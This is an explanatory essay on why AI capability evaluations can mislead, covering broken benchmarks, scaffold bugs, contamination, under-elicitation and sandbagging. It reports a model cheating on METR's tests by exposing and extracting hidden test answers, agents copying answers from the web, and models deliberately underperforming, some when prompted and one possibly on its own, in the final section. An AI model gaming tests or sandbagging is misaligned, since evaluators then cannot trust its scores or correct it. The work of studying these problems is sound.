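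Zhu and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, 13 of the 46 web-browser problems no longer worked because the websites had changed, which lowered one leading agent's score on that part by 28 percentage points. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill, overstated performance by about 32 points because of how it scored one attack, which involves making a database pause and inferring the contents from the delay. The scorer counted the attack as a success if the pause command appeared anywhere in the database's log, even if the command never ran.

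### Failures that are not the model's

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. They used a language model to search transcripts from three of the benchmarks for predefined patterns. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had encountered at least one barrier in its environment, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or an unavailable code library.

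The barrier did not necessarily cause the failure. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run included a failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded. The 40% is better read as the share of failures worth investigating. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that supplying missing tools often raises performance by more than 10%, so some barriers clearly do matter.

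Their review also lists scoring errors whose size is known. A scoring bug in a task suite from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

Refusals are a particular problem for dangerous-capability evaluations. A model that declines to write an attack gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. Kirgis and colleagues, three of whom work at AISI, distinguish hard refusals, in which the model explicitly declines, from soft refusals, in which it stops engaging without explanation. Scoring only the final answer misses both kinds, and a soft refusal is easy to mistake for incompetence even in the transcript. Neither kind supports a claim that the model lacks the capability,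 because an attacker may be able to get past the refusal.

Time limits also produce uninformative zeros. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model must submit a short program that computes the answer within 30 seconds. A model that uses the right method but writes code that is too slow scores zero on that problem. Whether more time or computing power would help is a question about elicitation, but an evaluator can at least count runs that hit a limit separately from those that ended in a wrong answer.

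A benchmark's instructions sometimes conflict with the scaffold's. The instructions in AssistantBench, a test of web research, were to return a blank if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer and set a separate flag to "false". Kapoor and colleagues found that models sometimes explained in the answer field why they were abstaining, and the scorer treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

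### What auditors found in well-known benchmarks

Four recent audits give an idea of how common faulty tasks are. None of these benchmarks was obscure or careless.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | Who judged | Tasks found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 programming problems | 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs | At least six engineers per problem, and a further team for anything flagged | 59.4% of the 138 |
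| SWE-bench Pro, 731 public programming tasks | 286 tasks flagged by an automated filter | AI agents with a researcher's final judgement; separately, five engineers per task | 200 on the agents' review, 249 on the engineers' |
| FrontierMath, 350 mathematics problems | The whole set | An AI-assisted review, then people | 42% of all problems |
| τ-bench Airline, 50 customer-service tasks | Transcripts from 13 models | Two language models, then a manual check | 25 of the 50 |

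The SWE-bench problems come from real open-source projects. The model is given the code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 35.5% of the audited problems had tests that required details of one particular solution. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description never mentioned, and another 5.1% had other flaws. In one case, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

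The 59.4% figure covers only problems that a strong model found difficult, so it isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. Faulty tests may therefore explain much of what looked like a limit of the models. Auditing the failures was a good way to find faults that lower a score, but it could not reveal lenient tests among the problems that o3 had solved.

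OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, audited that too, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If no model could pass a broken task, scores could not exceed about 70%, but the top score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, which is not enough to explain the whole excess. The rest must come from guesswork or from knowledge the models were not supposed to have.

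Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. The count rose after people reviewed them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in the June update, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the new version shows a significant increase in AI mathematical ability.

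Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier repair. In January 2026 the institute found a mistake in the statement of one problem in the hardest tier. It reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10% on that tier, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. The weaker models kept their old results. Rerunning only the stronger models is reasonable for ranking the leaders, but an inability claim is about the models with low scores, so those are the models to rerun.

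When Kirgis and colleagues dropped the 25 faulty tasks from τ-bench, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that models had averaged under 2% on the dropped tasks. Removing tasks that nearly every model fails raises the average whether the tasks are faulty or just hard, so the finding that these tasks were faulty depends on the manual check of each one rather than on the size of the increase.

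Error rates in tests of coding, mathematics and customer service may not apply to tests of weapons knowledge or hacking, but the incentive described earlier does. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified to find out whether the models or the tests were the reason progress had slowed. A developer whose model keeps scoring low on a weapons test has much less reason to check whether the test is at fault.

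### One scaffold bug, followed through

The best-documented scaffold bug comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which was built to eliminate common errors of this kind. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined the leaderboard's results on τ-bench Airline, where an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The leaderboard ran the same models in a scaffold written for that benchmark and in a general-purpose one. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the general-purpose scaffold scored 30%, 13 points lower than the specialised one.

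The scoring program runs only when a conversation formally ends. The general scaffold often finished its work, sent the customer a closing message and quit without formally ending the conversation. The program therefore scored only 51% of the general scaffold's conversations and stored the rest as failures, whereas it scored 98% of the specialised scaffold's. When Liu scored the unscored conversations from the saved records, the general scaffold's score rose to 43% and the gap between the two scaffolds closed.

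The defeater here is that the scorer never ran on some of the conversations. Liu's evidence removes that doubt and raises another, which needs its own evidence:

| Doubt | Evidence that would remove it | New doubt raised by that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer never ran on some conversations | Score them now, from the saved records | The records may not show what the agent did |
| The records may not show what the agent did | Keep only actions that match a tool call in the model's own output | The rescoring may differ from the original scoring |
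| The rescoring may differ from the original scoring | Rescore conversations that already had a valid result, and compare | The missing conversations ended differently from the ones compared |

The doubt about the records was well founded. The scorer works out the right answer by carrying out the correct actions in the same simulated booking system that the agent used, and the system logged those actions as the agent's. Liu found the scorer's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of those, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. Anyone who rescored the raw records would have credited agents with actions the scorer took.

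Liu's rescoring agreed with the original results in 97% of scored conversations for the specialised scaffold and 84% for the general one. Nearly all the disagreements for the general scaffold were original passes that the rescoring marked as failures, so the 43% is more likely to be too low than too high. Someone who accepted all of this would write 3|4. A small doubt about the rescoring remains because Liu ran it without the simulated customer.

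Most of the 13-point rise comes from tasks where the right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing also passes. On tasks that require a change, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. The strongest part of the finding is 23 conversations in which the agent made the required change but still scored zero. The equivalent in the cyber test would be a model that copied the secret file but reported this in a chat message instead of using the submission command, and was counted as one of the ten failures.

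Rescoring is meant to correct scores, but it can also make them wrong. In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Liu found that the official rescoring command misidentified four files and rebuilt the test without the simulated user's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. The command gave warnings about individual calls but no error, and it printed a score as usual.

Liu's main recommendation is to print, beside every score, the share of runs that the scorer reached. A label such as "Accuracy 30%, scored 51%" would have shown readers that the scorer did not reach about half the runs. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the findings from their own archive and added notices within about five weeks, but they have not changed the published scores.

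### Answers the model already had

Contamination means that a model saw the test problems or their solutions during training. OpenAI first suspected it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only" that its description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software introduced the setting.

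OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some problems. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have given them away, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The published examples prove that contamination happened at three companies, but not how often.

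An agent with web access can look up the answer. Kirgis and colleagues report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found agents taking the hidden strings for capture-the-flag challenges from blog posts. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents located the answers to a web-research test online. They also discarded one scaffold because its built-in examples included real test tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories.

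All of this makes a model look more able than it is, so the direct effect on a dangerous-capability evaluation is a false alarm. Contamination can still undermine a claim that a model lacks an ability, through Kaur's positive control, the reference model known to have that ability. If the reference model has memorised the answers, it will pass a test that nobody could pass honestly, and the evaluators will wrongly conclude that the test works. GPT-5.2 would have been a misleading control on those 31 problems. Leaked answers on some tasks can also offset broken tools on others, leaving an average that looks normal.

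### Cheating, and three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

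METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

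| How METR treats an attempt with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Under the usual rule, the model performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

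Each rule for scoring a cheating attempt assumes something about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. This is fair when deciding whether a model has demonstrated an ability, but not when claiming that it lacks one, because the attempt doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. When evaluators mark cheating as a failure, it therefore belongs among the faults that lower a score.

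Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the remaining tasks are representative. They weren't here, because METR was left with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success assumes that taking the shortcut is as good as doing the work, which is plainly false for most programming. It is less obviously false for a claim about hacking, where getting hold of hidden files is a large part of the skill.

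METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but it is no longer based on METR's own measurement. The trend predicts how a typical new model will perform, but the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot fully automate AI research has to hold for that particular model. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

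Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would eliminate the doubt. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat.

### How evaluators can remove these doubts

Reading transcripts catches most of the faults described so far. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to decide what they are looking for, check that the logs are complete, write a rule for identifying what they want to find, and test that rule against human judgement on transcripts they did not use to write it. To support a claim that a model cannot do something, evaluators should concentrate on the failed runs and accept some false alarms, because overlooking a failure the model did not cause is the worse mistake.

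A language model usually has to read long transcripts, and one objection is that this model needs evaluating too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out the task. That seems right, but in the SWE-bench Pro audit the agents' review classed 49 fewer tasks as broken than the engineers did, which suggests a margin of error.

Reading a transcript can reveal a server crash but often isn't enough to establish that the task was solvable. To check this, Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver, a program that carries out a known solution in the same environment and confirms that the scorer accepts it. One successful run removes doubts about the server, tools and scorer, at least for that solution.

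A solver that submits the known solution does not show that the scorer accepts other correct solutions. The tests for every SWE-bench problem were written around its original fix, so such a solver would have passed the "get_annotation" problem. Human trial runs can check for this fault by having someone who hasn't seen the solution attempt the task with exactly the instructions and tools that the model gets. This is more demanding than asking experts to review the task. Three engineers had reviewed each SWE-bench Verified problem in 2024, and the faults remained.

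Repeated runs expose intermittent faults, such as a service outage or a test that gives different results on the same code. A permanent fault produces the same zero every time, so a task that a strong model fails 64 times out of 64 may be too hard or may be broken. Zhu and colleagues treat consistent failure on easy tasks as a warning sign of a fault, and Kirgis and colleagues look for tasks on which the more capable models do worse than the others, which also hints at a fault.

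Zhu and colleagues compiled many of these precautions into a checklist. Evaluators who follow it state which versions of each tool they used, stop the test if an outside service fails, reset the environment between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and prove that the tasks are solvable. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, they found the pause-command fault and another that let agents pass through an unguarded server. But the checklist covers benchmark design, and Liu points out that a benchmark could satisfy it while the software that ran, logged and scored the attempts had every fault in the airline case, so an evaluator with ten failures to explain still has to check those ten runs.

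## Did the test draw out all the model can do?

Suppose a model fails a cyber test ten times, even though the simulated server is up, the tools work and the scorer makes no mistakes. Another team then gives the same model more time and a better way to remember what it has tried, and it breaks into the server. The first test's results are accurate, but its set-up was too weak to reveal the ability. This is under-elicitation, an undercutting defeater for the inference from how the model actually performed on the tasks to the best it can do.

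The size of the problem is the gap between the score the evaluators measured and the score somebody could obtain:

*gap = max S(e) − S(e₀)*

Here S(e) is the model's score under set-up e, e₀ is the set-up the evaluators used, and the maximum is over every set-up available to the people the developer is worried about. If those people could also use e₀, the gap cannot be negative. Apart from chance variation, the measured score is therefore a lower bound on the score they could get, but a claim that the model is unable to do something requires an upper bound.

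Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases the range of test set-ups on the effort a motivated bad actor would make. It acknowledges that there is always some further way to improve a model's performance, so testing has no obvious stopping point, and it leaves open how much effort is right.

### The wording of the prompt

Early work on prompts found that details that carry no meaning can have large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tried ten prompt layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, changing only details such as the punctuation after the word "Passage", the spacing between fields, or the use of capitals. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and for one open model, LLaMA-2-13B, the gap reached 76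 points. A wider search on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 found a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A layout that suited one model often did badly with another, so evaluators can't solve the problem by agreeing on one good template.

Those models are weak by today's standards. More recent measurements still find this sensitivity to wording, although none involves a frontier model on a dangerous task. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 graded research articles using different prompts with the same meaning, and the correlation between its grades and the reference grades ranged from 0.176 to 0.279. *AfriSyCo* (2026) reports that a paraphrase cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose a target answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. That test measures how easily a model is swayed, which is more a matter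 of behaviour than ability.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) is more troubling for anyone who relies on repeated runs. Models picked 20 genes from the same data under two prompts with similar meanings. Some models gave nearly the same list every time they got the same prompt, but their lists for the two prompts had very little in common. Repeating only one of the prompts would not have revealed this difference.

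Trying many wordings removes much of this doubt, and the search by Sclar and colleagues cost under $10 per task on average. To support a claim that a model can't do something, evaluators should report the best result across wordings, not the average, because an attacker will keep whichever wording works. The best of many noisy scores is a little too high, but overestimating the model's ability is safer than underestimating it.

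### The scaffold

The clearest recent case of a scaffold, or harness, limiting a model's performance is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game, but early models scored very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

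GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff watching the replays at first saw what ARC Prize had seen, a model that did not seem very bright. They then found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old moves, used compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens (fragments of text).

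In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

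| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

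Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, and the higher-scoring run cost less. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the Provider Adapter result was 34 points above the best Standard result.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same plain interface, and 62.7% is the right figure for that purpose. But anyone who took it as the limit of Astra's ability at these games would have underestimated the model by 37 points, and the logs would have contained no crash or scoring error to reveal the mistake. Comparing scores from different harnesses causes the opposite error, exaggerating the improvement between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness.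 When both models used that harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Strands Agents, which develops a software kit for agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The vendor is describing its own product, and the two scores may come from different games.

Testing a model without tools can hide an ability almost completely. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests how well models judge scientific ideas, using a frozen collection of evidence. On one family of tasks, accuracy was near zero when models answered directly and about two-thirds when they could use tools on that collection.

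### More attempts, and knowing whether they worked

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The models could submit answers repeatedly within a run, but only half the runs included feedback from the software on whether an answer was right.

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks. The gains ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where scores rose 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 with it. Such feedback is artificial for an open-ended expert question, but a hacker usually finds out immediately whether a break-in has worked. A cyber test that allows one submission and gives no feedback is therefore harder than the hacking it is meant to represent.

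Evaluators must also choose whether to use a budget for one long run or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget across ten runs instead of one, counting a task as solved if any run solved it, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

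Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, offer an explanation of why short runs can't simply replace long ones. The number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task varies within a fairly narrow range, so a run that stops well below that range will nearly always fail. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A hundred runs of 10 million tokens each would presumably all have failed, and the formula for repeated failures would have put the success rate below 3%, a limit that would be correct for runs of that length but couldn't be applied to longer ones.

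### The computing budget

Small token budgets used to be reasonable, because most models got stuck early and extra tokens helped very little. That changed in November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular. Models from then on productively used 10 to 50 times the usual budgets, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

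The token budget can have a large effect on headline results. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. This is because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a claim about danger.

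AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* still uses the 2.5-million limit for tracking trends because, without it, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. That is a sound reason for a trend line, and AISI states that results under the limit understate what models can do. A safety case that cites a time horizon measured this way needs to include that warning.

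Results vary a lot between subjects. McFadyen and colleagues compared the typical budgets of published tests with much larger ones, and added AISI's data from two cyber benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain | Still rising at the largest budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer models |
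| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Some models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six models |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some models |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| AISI capture-the-flag tasks | Not given | 50 million | Not given | All ten models |
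| The Last Ones | Not given | 100 million | Not given | Three of five models |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models. The cyber rows are more worrying for claims that a model lacks a capability, because none of the ten models' performance had levelled off even at 50 million tokens.

Larger token budgets don't always help. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two mid-sized open models did best on competition mathematics at 12,000 tokens and worse with more. Evaluators therefore need to test a range of budgets and take the best result.

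### Further training

Changing prompts, scaffolds and budgets leaves the model itself unchanged, but evaluators can also train it further. A developer that has trained a model to refuse harmful requests can test a version without that training, which rules out refusal as the cause of a zero score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends this because a test meant to put an upper limit on risk should use a model without safeguards that suppress its abilities.

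Fine-tuning on worked examples deals with ordinary under-elicitation, such as when a model has learned how an attack works but stops too early or uses its tools clumsily. It also makes a pass harder to interpret, since the model may have learned the skill from the examples. This matters less for a risk assessment, because an attacker with the same examples and access could fine-tune the model in the same way.

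A failure after fine-tuning is much better evidence than a failure before it, especially if attackers cannot fine-tune the model. The evaluators' set-up is then stronger than any attacker's, so the gap in the formula can fall below zero and the measured score can serve as an upper bound on misuse. Barnett and Thiergart think a determined state could steal the weights today, which would end that advantage. They also point out that nobody can train a model on examples that don't exist, such as examples of a kind of software vulnerability no human has found. A model that underperforms on purpose may resist fine-tuning for other reasons.

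### When scores level off

The natural way to remove the doubt is to increase the effort until the score stops rising, but it is easy to conclude too early that it has stopped. AISI finds that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points. If each doubling adds five points, raising the budget from 45 million to 50 million tokens adds less than one. An evaluator might then call the curve flat, although going on to 100 million would add another five.

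McFadyen and colleagues avoid this by looking at the whole of the last doubling:

*g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2*

where y(cap) is the score at the largest budget and g is the growth in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if g is below 1. For AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs each, this is a strict standard. One extra success in the second half of the budget would still count as weak growth, and two would not.

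Even a real plateau may show only the limit of the methods tried. Astra's scores in the Standard column, from low effort upwards, are 17.5%, 38.6%, 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7%. An evaluator with only that column could reasonably have guessed at a ceiling in the sixties. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) reports a similar case with Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. Drawing independent answers and keeping the best gave 80.0% at 1,000 tokens and 77.8% at 5,000, which looks like a plateau. A loop in which the model revised its work after feedback gave only 57.8% at 1,000 tokens, but 93.3% at 5,000 and at least 97.8% at 20,000.

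Flaws in the benchmark can also cause a plateau. On SWE-bench Pro, the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off at an average of 67% to 70%, and OpenAI's audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which leaves about 70% intact. The match may be a coincidence, but an evaluator would want to check whether the unsolved tasks are broken before attributing the plateau to the models.

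The objection is good, and McFadyen and colleagues raise it themselves, describing weak growth as a property of their protocol. A plateau removes the doubt that this scaffold needed more tokens, but the doubt about other scaffolds remains until evaluators have tried several substantially different ones. How much that doubt matters depends on how far the plateau lies below the danger threshold.

### Other teams, and what an attacker can afford

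A second team is useful to the extent that it works differently from the first. AISI and Irregular each used their own private tasks and found the same rise with budget, so it is unlikely that one group's software produced the effect. But both compressed the model's history in a similar way, so they could have missed the same problem. ARC Prize and OpenAI both blamed the model when they first read the ARC-AGI-3 replays, and OpenAI got further by comparing the harness with its own products. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. For elicitation, that would mean hiring a team to make the model succeed and rewarding the team when it does.

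No set of teams will try everything, so a developer may do better to compare its effort with a particular attacker's. The attacker in the cyber template was a data analyst with $1,000. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so $1,000 buys about a hundred average runs, while AISI ran each task five times.

Developers need many more runs than the attacker's hundred. To be 95% confident that a hundred attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, they must show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05%. That takes about 5,840 runs without a success, which would cost roughly $58,000 for a single task. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the evaluators' set-up is at least as good as the analyst's. Few evaluators will pay that much for every task, so it is worth looking at how far the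 failed runs got as well as counting them.

Irregular proposes a simpler measure, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the token budget per run grows, this cost tends to fall, then rise again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is what a sensible attacker would pay per success. If every attempt fails, evaluators can only set a lower bound on the cost per success. For example, ten failures at $10 each are compatible with a cost per success as low as $39.

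Developers seldom publicly compare the effort they put into testing with the effort a likely attacker would make. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions a rule of always putting in more effort than a likely attacker, but calls it probably too conservative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives half marks on this point to one developer, whose framework lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools but does not explain why its efforts would match those of the attackers the developer has in mind.

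### A margin for later improvements

Elicitation techniques improve after a model's release, and tokens get cheaper. A developer can allow for this by setting its threshold for action well below the level it considers dangerous, but it is hard to say how far below. Suppose the dangerous level is a cyber task that takes an expert 8 hours. A model with a measured horizon of 2 hours is at a quarter of that level, but AISI's larger budget alone would raise its horizon to 14 hours. The new scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo raised its score on memory errors by 66 points, and few developers would leave a margin that wide.

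Margins based on older models are also likely to be too small, because AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra computing. Developers may also keep training a model after the test. AISI first reported on one version of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before.

Barnett and Thiergart distrust all margins. They mainly criticize the safety buffer between a warning sign and the dangerous ability it is supposed to precede in future models. They argue that the two could appear together, and that one advance in elicitation could raise both at once. The same argument applies to a margin for an existing model, because evaluators can only estimate its size from past surprises, and the next surprise could be larger.

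This is a fair reason not to rely on a margin alone. How much a margin helps depends on what the developer can still do when someone finds a better technique. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test with the new technique, add safeguards or withdraw the model, so the margin only has to last until the next test. If the developer has published the weights, the margin has to cover every technique found later.

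## Could the model have underperformed on purpose?

Suppose the evaluators of the cyber test fix the server, supply good tools, raise the budget and try many wordings of the prompt, and the model still fails ten times. It may lack the ability, or it may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. If it is sandbagging, the ten failures don't show that it couldn't have succeeded.

A model may score below its true ability for several reasons. The developer may train it to do badly on dangerous-capability tests to avoid the safeguards that a high score would require. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a developer could also cause underperformance by accident. Training meant to delete dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and training meant to stop a model refusing may remove the open refusals but leave silent underperformance.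 The model may also hold back because a low score serves some goal, such as getting released. Or it may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently, perhaps more cautiously, without aiming to lower its score.

Each origin calls for different evidence. Outsiders need their own access to the model and its training records to rule out a dishonest developer. If a model reacts to obvious tests, more realistic tests should help. A model that holds back for reasons of its own is the hardest case, because most of the evidence comes from the model's behaviour.

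### One doubt that applies to every test

A crashed server spoils one test, and evaluators can compensate by running others. Suppose they run three, each with a one-in-five chance of a hidden fault that makes success impossible. Each test is long enough that a capable model would succeed if there were no fault. If the faults are unrelated, the probability that a capable model fails all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. An incapable model is then 125 times as likely as a capable one to fail all three.

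Now suppose that the tests are sound, but there is a one-in-five chance that a capable model would sandbag on all of them. The probability that it fails all three is then 0.2, and the ratio is only 5. Thirty tests would leave it at 5. In general,

*P(fails every test | capable) = s + (1 − s) · f₁ · f₂ · … · f_k*

where s is the chance that a capable model would sandbag on every test, and f₁ to f_k are the chances that it would fail each test while doing its best. More tests shrink the product of the f's but leave s untouched, so the ratio can never exceed 1/s. To get past that limit, evaluators need evidence of another kind, which bears on s itself. One in five is an invented figure, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one.

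### Models that researchers made to underperform

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes the design of two early studies from 2024. In the study that introduced the term, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions if the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model complied, although it readily gave the right answers under control instructions. In the other study, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if more than half its answers were correct. It did worse than without that warning and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

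Both studies show that models can underperform selectively, but they are weak evidence of how often a model would do so unprompted, because the researchers supplied either the instruction or the motive. The newsletter *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 System Cards* reports a possible unprompted case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex occasionally underperformed on tests such as biology trivia without being told to. It suggests a fairly innocent explanation, that training data now contain enough material on safety tests for models to have learned to "behave well" in them.

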